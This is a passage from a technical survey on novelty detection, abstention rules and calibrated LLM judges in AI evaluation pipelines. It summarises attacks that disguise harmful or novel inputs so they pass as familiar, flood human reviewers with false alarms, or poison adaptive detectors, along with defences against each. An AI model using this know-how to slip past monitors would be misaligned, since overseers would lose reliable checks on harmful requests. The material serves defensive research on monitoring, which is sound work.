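Most of the novel inputs in the tests so far were not chosen to fool the detector. But a novelty detector is a learned function with a threshold, like the evaluators it protects, so an attacker can search for a novel input that it scores as familiar. A high AUROC offers little protection against this, because it measures how well the detector separates randomly chosen novel inputs from familiar ones, and an attacker needs to find only one that the detector misses.

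Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, use a stricter measure, the worst-case AUROC. If S is the novelty score, x a known input and z a novel one, it is the probability that

min S(z′) > S(x),

where the minimum covers every altered version z′ of the novel input that the attacker is allowed to make. Image researchers usually limit how far the attacker can change each pixel. A limit of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale, which a person can't see.

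### Passing as known, or flooding the reviewers

An attacker may alter a novel input to pass as known, or a known input to look novel. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with a self-driving car. The car may take a mailbox for a stop sign if the mailbox has been altered to pass as a known object. It may also reject a stop sign that has been altered to look novel, and so fail to stop.

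In a routed pipeline, achieving the first aim gets a harmful request past the novelty detector and on to an evaluator that can't judge it. Achieving the second creates false alarms. Suppose a pipeline handles 10,000 ordinary inputs a day and flags 1% of them. An attacker who adds 1,000 harmless questions that all get flagged as novel raises the number of flags from 100 to 1,100, and reviewers have limited time to check them. This attack may not take much skill, since the monitor described earlier flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations.

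Achieving the second aim can also help achieve the first. If an operator raises the threshold to reduce the flood, or adds the strange inputs to the detector's reference data, harmful novel inputs pass more easily.

### Image tests from 2022 and 2024

In 2022 the best detectors were slightly better than people at distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, a near-novelty task. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, took 128 of the novel images and changed each pixel by at most 1/255 to make them look familiar to the detector. The attack used full knowledge of the detector.

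| Score | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| CLIP, comparing images with class names | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

Under attack, three of the four scores tended to rate the novel images as more familiar than real known ones. The attack also made a picture of a crab, a known class, look novel. It worked even on novel images very unlike the known classes. On pictures of house numbers, the Mahalanobis score fell from 0.994 to 0.345.

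Under attack, averaging two models' relative Mahalanobis distance scores gave an AUROC of 0.786, compared with about 0.69 for either model alone. The size of the image the attack could alter mattered even more. The detector enlarges these small images before processing them, and Fort had altered the enlarged versions, which have 144 times as many pixels. When the attack could change only the original small image, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell only to 0.931.

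Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors on known images altered to make the classifier choose the wrong label, but not to fool the detector. On ImageNet, under a standard attack, the Mahalanobis score separated altered from unaltered images almost perfectly, and its relative version had an AUROC of 0.952. Nearest neighbour scored 0.557. The maximum softmax probability scored 0.041, probably because the attack made the classifier very confident in the wrong label. Under another attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, the Mahalanobis score was no better than chance.

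Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with changes of 1/255. Nine detectors, set to accept 95% of ordinary images, flagged at most 13% of the altered ones. The researchers consider this correct, because a slightly altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. An attacker can therefore cause a router to misroute a known kind of input that the novelty detector correctly does not flag.

### Training on altered examples

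The obvious defence is to include such attacks in training. Chen and colleagues did this with ALOE, which extends outlier exposure. As before, the classifier learns to label known inputs x correctly and to give every class the same probability on outliers x′. But each example is first altered to be as difficult as possible:

L = average of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + λ × average of max ℓ(f(x′ + δ), u).

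Each maximum is over the allowed changes δ. The table gives AUROC averaged over six sets of novel images. In the "attacked" columns, both known and novel images have changes of up to 1/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Altered known images, no outliers | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.413 |
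| Altered known images, unaltered outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.538 |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.612 |

On ordinary images, ALOE barely lowered AUROC for CIFAR-10 but lowered it by four points for CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy stayed almost the same. But even on CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of attacked known images also accepted 54% of attacked novel ones.

ALOE also depends on which outliers it is trained on. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual varied photographs with digits or random noise, and detection got much worse, especially under attack. They explain this with a simple model in which known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, novel inputs follow one with mean 4, both have a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers also centre on 4, the classifier puts its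 boundary at 2 and misses about 7% of attacked novel inputs. If they centre on 7, the boundary moves to 3.5 and the classifier misses half of those inputs.

Mirzaei and colleagues therefore generate outliers that are varied and close to the known images but show something different.

### Certified bounds

Testing a detector against attacks can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Meinke and colleagues found that two earlier defences, ACET and ATOM, were much less robust than reported when the attacks were better adapted to them. A certificate avoids this problem by proving a limit on the effect of any allowed change to the input.

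Interval bound propagation is one way to compute such a limit, and *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) uses it in a method called GOOD. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then works out the range of each unit's output, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges get looser with every layer, so GOOD needs a shallow network, which classifies less accurately.

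ProoD, the method that Meinke and colleagues propose, keeps an ordinary deep classifier and adds a small certified network that estimates q(x), the probability that the input is known. The final probability of class k is

p_k(x) = q(x) × c_k(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K,

where c_k(x) is the deep classifier's probability. Suppose there are three classes and the certificate shows that q can't exceed 0.1 for any allowed version of a novel image. Even if an attacker drives c_k to 1, the final probability can't exceed 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4.

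The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the known images and house numbers as the novel ones. Only the novel images are changed, by at most 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

| Method | Accuracy on known images | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | none |
| ATOM (trains on altered outliers) | 93.6% | 0.944 | 0.241 | none |
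| GOOD | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD loses no performance on ordinary images, but its guarantee is weak. With CIFAR-100 as the known images, its guaranteed AUROC for house numbers was only 0.197, whereas random scores would guarantee 0.5. Meinke and colleagues also report that no method at the time gave a useful bound on FPR@95. The certificate covers only altered novel inputs, so it does not prevent large numbers of false alarms.

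*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate that works with any network and needs no extra training, though it limits the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that certified defences couldn't compete with training on attacked examples in a common test that allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

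### Newer defences

Recent defences do better, but attacks still weaken them considerably. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) found that none of the earlier detectors tested beat chance at 8/255. Its method trains the network so that a slightly displaced input drifts back towards a stable point, with separate points for known and novel inputs. This raised AUROC under attack from 37.8% to 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as novel. The gain is large but not certified, and ACET and ATOM also looked stronger before better attacks appeared.

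*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that requires no retraining. ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of each image and takes the median. If the median suggests a known image, ROSS rates the image as even more familiar when the 25 scores agree closely. ROSS is about equally robust to attacks that make unfamiliar images look familiar and attacks that make familiar images look unfamiliar, whereas some earlier defences against one kind of attack made the other easier.

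The attack changes novel images by up to 8/255 to make them look known. Adding noise makes ROSS more robust only up to a point and makes detection worse on ordinary images, as these AUROC figures for CIFAR-10 show.

| Noise level | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

No setting gives good detection in both columns. With CIFAR-100 as the known images, every version of ROSS scored below 0.5 at this attack strength.

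The choice of attack also affects these results. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier studies for testing only one type of attack, and averages its own results over five attacks and one test without an attack. This covers more attacks, but an attacker would use whichever one works best, so the worst result matters more than the average.

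A detector can meet its guarantee on false alarms while missing almost all novel inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector that updates itself during use. The simulated attacker moved the features of each novel input part of the way towards its nearest known input. The detector caught 61.5% of novel inputs with no movement, 21.6% when they were moved a quarter of the distance, and 0.4% at three quarters. The false-alarm rate stayed at about 5% and even fell slightly, so an operator watching only that rate would not have seen the drop in detection.

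### Whether harmful prompts have to look unusual

The image results don't carry over directly to text. An attacker can't change a word by 1/255, as they could a pixel value, and a reader may notice a strange word. But someone attacking a language model can rewrite the whole request instead of staying close to an original prompt, and a guarantee about small changes to one input doesn't cover a completely different wording.

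Ganguly and colleagues claim that attacks must depart from ordinary language. This is plausible for attacks that a program finds by trying strings of characters, because nothing in that search favours readable text. An attacker can also disguise a request only so far, since the model still has to be able to follow it.

A prompt can have an unusual purpose but ordinary wording, such as a request for malicious code disguised as a medical case history. The researchers' own detector performed close to chance on short, plain questions, and perplexity did worse than chance on one hand-written jailbreak.

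Past attacks are also a biased sample. Many date from before anyone screened prompts for unusual wording, so attackers had no reason to avoid it. Once a pipeline blocks odd-looking prompts, the attacks that remain will tend to look ordinary. Such a filter is still worth having if it takes little compute, because it removes the easiest attacks, but its detection rate will probably be lower on new attacks than on old ones.

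### Domain certification for language models

Another approach is to check the model's response, which the attacker controls only indirectly. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model gives a particular off-topic response, whatever the prompt.

The VALID method uses two language models: a large, general main model L and a small guide model G. G is trained only on text from the permitted domain and never sees the prompt, so the prompt can't influence it directly.

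1. L writes a response y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. VALID compares L(y|x), the probability that L gave this response, with G(y), the probability that the guide gives the same text.
3. It accepts the response if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold set by the developer.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system abstains.

An accepted response must satisfy L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), and L has at most T attempts. The probability that the whole system M gives the response y is therefore bounded for every possible prompt:

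M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

Suppose a medical chatbot uses k = 5 and T = 1, and an attacker tries to get L to write 20 tokens about deck cargo. If the guide assigns each token a probability of 0.001, G(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰ and the bound is about 10⁻³⁰. For a medical answer with guide probabilities of 0.05 per token, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the answer.

Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter main model and a guide about a fortieth of its size. At the threshold that best separated the two groups, VALID rejected 99% of general-knowledge responses and 1% of medical ones. The responses came from ordinary datasets, not attacks. But to bound every off-topic response in the test set at 10⁻⁵, VALID had to reject 15% of medical responses. On a medical benchmark that counts an answer only if it is correct and VALID accepts it, the score fell from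 73.4% with no bound to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

The bound limits the probability of each exact response, not the total probability of going off topic. Emde and colleagues suggest that a system that receives 10 requests a second would need a bound of about 10⁻⁹ to keep off-topic responses from a given set to one a year. At that rate, the bound limits any single response to about 0.3 expected appearances a year. But a set of 1,000 responses could still produce about 300, and there are vastly more than 1,000 ways to write an off-topic answer. The developer can't list them all, so the certificate covers only the sample the developer checked.

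If the guide works well, a medicine evaluator behind such a chatbot should receive fewer answers about cargo, but it still has to judge whether the medical answers are right. The guide is too small to do that reliably, and it can't check whether a response fits the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a normal answer from a tax chatbot, but VALID might also accept it when a user asks how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the guide can detect the word "shower".

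## Deciding when to abstain

A novelty score is useful only if the pipeline acts on it. To choose between judging an input and escalating it, a developer has to compare the harm of a wrong verdict with the harm of giving no verdict.

### Chow's rule and the cost of novelty

The classic rule, named after C. K. Chow, deals with ambiguous inputs. Suppose the top option is right with probability p, a wrong choice carries a penalty of 1, and escalation carries a penalty of 0.3. The expected penalty for judging is 1 − p, so the pipeline should judge when 1 − p is below 0.3 and otherwise escalate. The rule works for a router choosing a domain and for an evaluator choosing a verdict.

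With these penalties, the rule escalates the lawsuit question, whose top probability was 0.48. It sends the ship question to the medicine evaluator because its top probability was 0.73, which doesn't account for the chance that no known domain fits.

The remedy is to add a term for novelty. Suppose an input has a top probability of 0.9 and a 5% chance of being novel. Judging a novel input costs 10, perhaps because the worthless verdict looks like any other and people act on it. The expected cost of judging is then

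0.95 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.095 + 0.5 = 0.595.

Escalation costs 0.3, so the pipeline should escalate. Without the novelty term, judging would appear to cost only 0.1.

Most of the 0.595 comes from the small chance that the input is novel. With these losses, the pipeline should escalate whenever that chance exceeds 3%, however confident the classifier is, because 0.03 × 10 already equals the loss from escalating.

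Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove that the best possible rule has this form. Let r(x) be the expected cost of an ordinary error if the input x is known. Let g(x) be how many times more probable x is among novel inputs than among known ones, and let π be the share of novel inputs in the traffic. If judging a novel input costs c_n and escalating any input costs c_e, the pipeline should judge when

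r(x) + (c_n − c_e) × (π / (1 − π)) × g(x) < c_e.

The odds that the input is novel are π / (1 − π) times g(x). A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, so the left side is 0.1 + 9.7/19, or about 0.61. This differs slightly from 0.595 because the formula rearranges the comparison, which never changes the decision.

A developer who can't quantify how bad errors are can set limits instead, such as accepting at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. Franc and colleagues show that the best rule still compares r(x) + μg(x) with a threshold, where the limits determine the weight μ. This version doesn't require knowing π.

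### Why one confidence threshold can't do both jobs

Chow's rule uses only r(x), and a pure novelty detector uses only g(x). In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive both as special cases of the combined rule. They also show that a threshold on the top probability can fail badly.

Suppose there is a fourth domain, shipping, that the router wasn't trained on. The table gives the true probabilities for three questions. A perfect router trained on only the other three domains would divide each of their probabilities by the sum of the three, which gives the last column.

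| Question | Medicine | Law | Code | Shipping | Top probability reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Question A is probably from a known domain and question B is probably novel, but the router assigns both the same top probability. It assigns a higher one to question C, which is the most likely of the three to be novel, so any threshold that rejects C also rejects A.

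In this setting, Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the best rule rejects an input when its reported top probability is *above* a limit that varies from input to input, the opposite of usual practice. For question C, the router reports a probability of 0.90 for medicine when the true probability is 0.09. This tenfold increase can happen only if the unseen domain holds most of the probability. The router can't apply the rule because it doesn't have the true probability.

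The proof concerns the worst case. On real data, low confidence often accompanies novelty, as the image benchmarks showed, so a threshold on it is better than nothing. But a second score can help even when the first works fairly well. In a simulation by Franc and colleagues, methods had to accept 70% of known inputs and no more than 20% of novel ones. A method that used only g(x) met both requirements and misclassified 15.7% of the known inputs it accepted. Combining g(x) with r(x) cut this to 13.3%. No threshold on r(x) alone met both requirements. AUROC was 0.88 both for g(x) alone and for the combination, despite the improvement.

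The simulation used the true values of r(x) and g(x), which a real pipeline has to estimate. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways to estimate them. A developer with only known inputs can combine existing confidence and novelty scores. A developer who also has a sample of traffic that mixes known and novel inputs can train a model to estimate both quantities. Most pipelines could supply such a sample from their logs, although it would contain only the kinds of novel input that have already arrived.

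Some researchers prefer a single score that covers every reason for error. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) proposes scores based on the margins between raw logits, partly because scores computed after softmax are sensitive to the logits' scale. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) compares how probable an input is among those the model gets right and among those it gets wrong, regardless of what kind of shift caused the errors. A single score is appealing for evaluators because an evaluator needn't reject a novel input that it judges correctly. But a developer has few examples of the errors that novel inputs will cause. A single score also can't reflect a penalty of 10 for one kind of error and 1 for another.

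### Conformal p-values

A Mahalanobis distance of 80 isn't a probability, and the number alone doesn't reveal where the threshold should go. Conformal prediction, a set of methods that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer described in a 2005 book, offers a way to set one. The developer computes the novelty scores of n familiar inputs in a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training. A new input with score s then gets the p-value

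p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

Suppose the calibration set has 99 medical, legal and coding questions, and two of them score at least as high as the ship question. The ship question's p-value is then 3/100, or 0.03. A pipeline that flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less would flag the question.

This threshold limits false alarms to 5%. A new question of the same kind as the 99 calibration questions is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top five. The only assumption is that the 100 questions are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

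The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 examples, the rate for a particular set could easily be 3% or 7%. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples.

The calculation doesn't limit misses. A detector that assigned scores at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of novel inputs. If veterinary questions have the same features as medical ones, a real detector will also catch only about 5% of them.

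A p-value of 0.03 also doesn't mean that the ship question has a 3% chance of coming from a known domain. On a day with 10,000 ordinary inputs and 100 novel ones, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 500 false flags. Even if the detector caught every novel input, five out of six flags would be false. A p-value therefore can't replace the chance of novelty in the cost rule.

### Estimating how often new topics arrive

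The cost rule needs the share of novel inputs, π, which is hard to measure because nobody has labelled them. A classical statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, offers a starting point. It estimates the chance that the next item belongs to a class not seen so far as

number of classes seen exactly once / number of items seen.

If someone sorts 1,000 logged questions into narrow topics and 30 topics occur exactly once, about 3% of new questions should be on topics missing from the log. This is because, if each logged question were removed in turn and compared with the other 999, exactly 30 of the 1,000 would have a topic that none of the others share.

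Not all of that 3% falls outside the known domains. A question about a rare disease may be the first of its kind and still suit the medicine evaluator. The estimate also depends on how narrow the topics are, and it assumes that future questions are exchangeable with logged ones. That assumption fails for attacks and for questions prompted by a sudden event.

Even a rough estimate of π is useful in the cost rule. If π is 3%, the novelty term for an input on which the detector gives no evidence either way is 9.7 × 0.03/0.97, or 0.30, which alone equals the cost of escalation. An input with a top probability of 0.9 is therefore worth judging only if the detector's output indicates that such an input is at least 1.5 times as probable among known inputs as among novel ones. A developer with a weak detector would have to escalate nearly everything or accept that the pipeline will judge some novel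 inputs.

### Trust or Escalate

Other methods limit the error rate among the verdicts that an LLM judge gives. The best known comes from Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*. Their judges pick the better of two responses, and a verdict counts as correct if it matches the preference of most human annotators. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement, and a permitted chance δ of missing it, usually 10%. The method has three steps:

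1. **Estimate confidence.** The judge sees five examples of one annotator's preferences before it compares the two responses. It repeats the comparison with examples from four other annotators. The confidence is the average probability of the preferred response, so it is low when these "simulated annotators" disagree.
2. **Choose a threshold.** On a calibration set of about 500 human-labelled comparisons, the method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and gradually loosens it. At each threshold it counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It stops before this limit exceeds the permitted error rate.
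3. **Build a cascade.** The cheapest judge goes first and passes on the comparisons it isn't confident about. The next judge gets its own threshold, calibrated only on comparisons that the earlier judge passed on. If the last judge isn't confident either, the system abstains. With three judges, each gets a third of δ, so that their chances of failure add up to at most δ.

The upper limit in step 2 makes the test strict. Suppose a single judge is allowed to be wrong up to 10% of the time, δ is 10%, and a threshold accepts 100 calibration verdicts. The threshold passes with five errors, which give an upper limit of about 9.1%, but fails with six, which raise the limit to slightly above 10%.

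Jung and colleagues repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. The table shows the share of comparisons that received a verdict, then the share of splits that met the target. The simplest baseline assumes GPT-4's stated probability is accurate. The other baseline uses the calibration set but omits the upper limit. TL;DR contains summaries of forum posts, Chatbot Arena contains conversations between users and chatbots, and Auto-J is a smaller benchmark for judges.

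| Data and target agreement | GPT-4's probability at face value | GPT-4, no upper limit | Trust or Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 89.6% / 42.0% | 57.7% / 47.5% | 55.7% / 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 95.2% / 0.1% | 60.9% / 54.4% | 63.2% / 91.0% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 72.0% / 2.4% | 42.9% / 56.5% | 42.6% / 90.2% |

The method achieved the guaranteed 90% success rate on all three datasets. Without the upper limit, calibration worked only about half the time, as expected when the threshold is set right at the target. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts, and two cheaper models gave the rest.

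Most of the benefit of simulated annotators seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, not from imitating particular people. They cut GPT-4's calibration error on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, from 0.217 to 0.095. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the error still fell to 0.113. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as querying GPT-4 once. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much and still gave a verdict on 60.9% of comparisons.

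The judges abstained mostly on ambiguous comparisons. On average, 90% of human annotators sided with the majority on comparisons the judges decided, compared with 82% on those where they abstained. Abstaining on ambiguous comparisons follows Chow's rule, but it isn't evidence that the confidence score detects novelty. If the medicine judge compares two answers about deck cargo, all five simulated annotators may prefer the more fluent one, which would produce a high confidence score.

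### Successors in 2026

Asking for confidence differently can reduce the number of calls. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and averages the probabilities. If the judge gives a response 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, so a judge that merely favours the first position looks uncertain.

SCOPE also has a more lenient threshold test. With a permitted error rate α, it picks the loosest threshold for which

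errors − α × accepted verdicts ≤ −1

on the calibration set. At α = 10%, a threshold that accepts 100 verdicts can include nine errors, whereas Trust or Escalate's test allows five. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, SCOPE gave verdicts on between 25% and 54% of comparisons, depending on the judge. Badshah and colleagues report 17% to 23% for Trust or Escalate, but they used a version that counts the simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities. That leaves only three possible confidence levels and makes the threshold hard to adjust.

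SCOPE accepts more verdicts partly because its guarantee is weaker, limiting the error rate only on average over calibration sets. With a specialised 8-billion-parameter judge on MT-Bench, the average error was 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across splits, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. The proof also has a gap, because it treats the new comparison as interchangeable with the calibration ones after the threshold is fixed. SCOPE fits the threshold to the calibration comparisons, so error rates tend to be lower on those than on new ones. The average error stayed at or below the target in the tests on matching data, so the gap may matter little in practice.

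Trust or Escalate also assumes that higher confidence goes with fewer errors, but Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found cases where it didn't in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They trained a small neural network to estimate confidence from the judge's probabilities under many combinations of examples. Training penalises the network unless it scores verdicts that match human preferences higher than those that don't, by a margin that changes as the network learns. The table shows how often cascades of newer open models met a target of 85% agreement, which the method is supposed to do at least 90% of the time.

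| Data | Cascade 1, simulated annotators | Cascade 1, trained network | Cascade 2, simulated annotators | Cascade 2, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |

The trained network helps in all eight cases but reaches 90% in only two. It also needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset.

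Badly ordered confidence scores probably don't explain all of these failures. If the candidate thresholds are fixed in advance, a test that stops at the first failure approves a bad threshold only if it wrongly approves the first bad one it reaches, which happens with probability at most δ. Poor ordering should therefore mainly cause more abstention. But when Jin and colleagues used the first cascade's stated probabilities on HH-RLHF, the cascade accepted 58.6% of comparisons and missed the target in every split. A correctly applied test should have rejected nearly all of the comparisons, so the cause may lie in how they ran it.

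The methods above compare two responses. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) instead uses a judge to decide whether a single factual answer is correct. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and assesses the answer again under a second threshold, abstaining if still uncertain. With a 20% limit on errors, this raised the share from 7% to 82% for answers that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge could assess on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Search made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, which the second threshold is meant to catch.

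The formal guarantee covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main version searches many pairs on the calibration data and keeps the best. The paper includes a stricter variant that corrects for this search. Observed error rates stayed below the limit even without the correction.

### When new inputs differ from the calibration set

All of these guarantees assume that new inputs resemble the calibration set, which novel inputs by definition do not. The calibration set contains no questions about deck cargo, so it provides no information about how often the judge gets them wrong or whether the judge is less confident when it does.

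The overall error rate may barely reveal the problem. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of the familiar comparisons it accepts and on 50% of the novel ones, which is no better than chance. If 5% of accepted comparisons are novel, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50%, or 12%. Adding a representative share of novel comparisons to the calibration set would bring the overall error rate back under 10%, but the method could achieve this by being stricter on all comparisons and still be wrong on half of the novel ones it accepts.

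Jung and colleagues tested a milder change, in which the calibration and test sets contained responses from different models. At a target of 85%, the success rate was still 91.0%, and the share of comparisons with a verdict fell to 55.4%. The conversations still came from Chatbot Arena, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar subjects.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues tested for drift by repeating their web searches for the same questions about three months later. The searches returned substantially different pages, but error rates stayed below their limits with the old thresholds. They state that the method must be recalibrated if the task, answering model or judge changes.

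The SCOPE paper reports a harder test, in which the threshold is calibrated on one benchmark and applied to another. The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a 10% limit. Each cell gives the error rate among accepted verdicts, then the share of verdicts accepted.

| Calibrated on | Tested on MT-Bench | Tested on RewardBench | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
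| MT-Bench | 10.0% / 50.6% | 3.5% / 67.4% | 9.0% / 50.5% |
| RewardBench | 19.3% / 98.0% | 9.8% / 98.2% | 20.3% / 97.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.7% / 56.2% | 3.8% / 71.3% | 9.9% / 55.2% |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three benchmarks for this judge. A threshold calibrated there let through about twice the permitted errors on the other two. Across all four judges, the error rate in these cases was between 15% and 20%. Calibrating on a harder benchmark and testing on RewardBench led to needless abstention and few errors.

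The judge calibrated on RewardBench accepted about 98% of comparisons on all three benchmarks, so an operator could not have told from the abstention rate that the error rate had doubled. Abstention prevented almost no errors on MT-Bench, where the same judge is wrong 21.7% of the time if it never abstains. The benchmarks differ mainly in difficulty and source, and all contain fairly ordinary requests to AI systems. None of the four papers on LLM judges reports a test on a subject missing from the calibration set.

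### Correcting for shift

Some kinds of shift can be corrected. Badshah and colleagues cite a method for covariate shift by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues, which gives each calibration example a weight,

w(x) = probability of x in new traffic / probability of x in the calibration set.

Suppose 90% of calibration questions are in standard English and 10% are in slang, and the judge is wrong on 5% of the standard questions and 20% of the slang ones. Its average error is 6.5%. If half of the new traffic is slang, standard questions get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and slang questions get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error is then 12.5%, the correct figure for the new traffic, so the developer knows to tighten the threshold.

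The correction can't handle a question about deck cargo, because such questions have zero probability in the calibration set. The weight would be infinite, and there would be no calibration example to apply it to. A less obvious problem arises when a new input resembles a known domain. A veterinary question may be similar enough to medical ones to get an ordinary weight. But the method assumes that similar inputs have the same correct verdicts, and that assumption can fail here because a dose that is safe for a person may kill a cat.

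A developer can at least keep some novel inputs from reaching the judge by running a novelty detector first. The judge's threshold should then come from calibration inputs that the detector accepted, preferably ones that played no part in setting the detector's own threshold. If the judge's guarantee limits errors on familiar inputs to α and a share ν of its verdicts concerns novel inputs, its overall error rate is at most

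(1 − ν)α + ν,

even if every verdict on a novel input is wrong. With α at 10% and ν at 2%, this is 11.8%. The developer can't calculate ν from the detector's false-alarm rate, because it depends on how many novel inputs the detector misses. It has to come from people who check a random sample of the inputs that received verdicts. If they check 300 and find no novel ones, ν is probably below 1%.

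## Where a flagged input should go

A pipeline can send an input it flags as novel to a generalist evaluator, every specialist at once, a stronger judge or a person. It can also block the input until someone decides what to do with it. The choice depends heavily on the number of flags, most of which will usually be false alarms.

### The daily load

Suppose a pipeline receives a million inputs a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are novel and harmful. A monitor with 45% recall flags 450 of them. (The MOOD monitor with both novelty detectors averaged about that recall, counting known harms.) If it also flags 1% of the other 999,000 inputs, that adds 9,990 false alarms, so only about 4% of the day's 10,440 flags are correct.

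Reviewing every flagged input at two minutes each would take 348 hours a day, which would require 58 people reviewing for six hours each. The other 550 harmful inputs would still get through, because no reviewer would see them.

An automatic second check can shorten the queue. Suppose a second evaluator catches 90% of the harmful inputs among the flags and clears 95% of the harmless ones. It sends reviewers 405 harmful inputs and about 500 harmless ones, so 45% of the remaining flags are correct, and people can review them in about 30 hours. It also clears 45 harmful inputs by mistake. These figures assume an evaluator that can judge novel inputs, which the pipeline lacked.

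### A generalist, or every specialist at once

Sending each flagged input to a generalist takes one extra call, so 10,440 flagged inputs add about 1% to a million ordinary calls. A generalist can catch harms that fall between the specialists' domains, unless it learned the same categories they did.

A guard model trained elsewhere is a more independent check, but it may not follow the developer's rules. Mo and colleagues tested nine guard models on GuardZoo without further training and found them 45% to 77% accurate at separating safe from unsafe conversations. The versions they trained on GuardZoo's categories reached 87% to 89%. Some of this gap probably reflects different definitions of "unsafe" rather than worse judgment.

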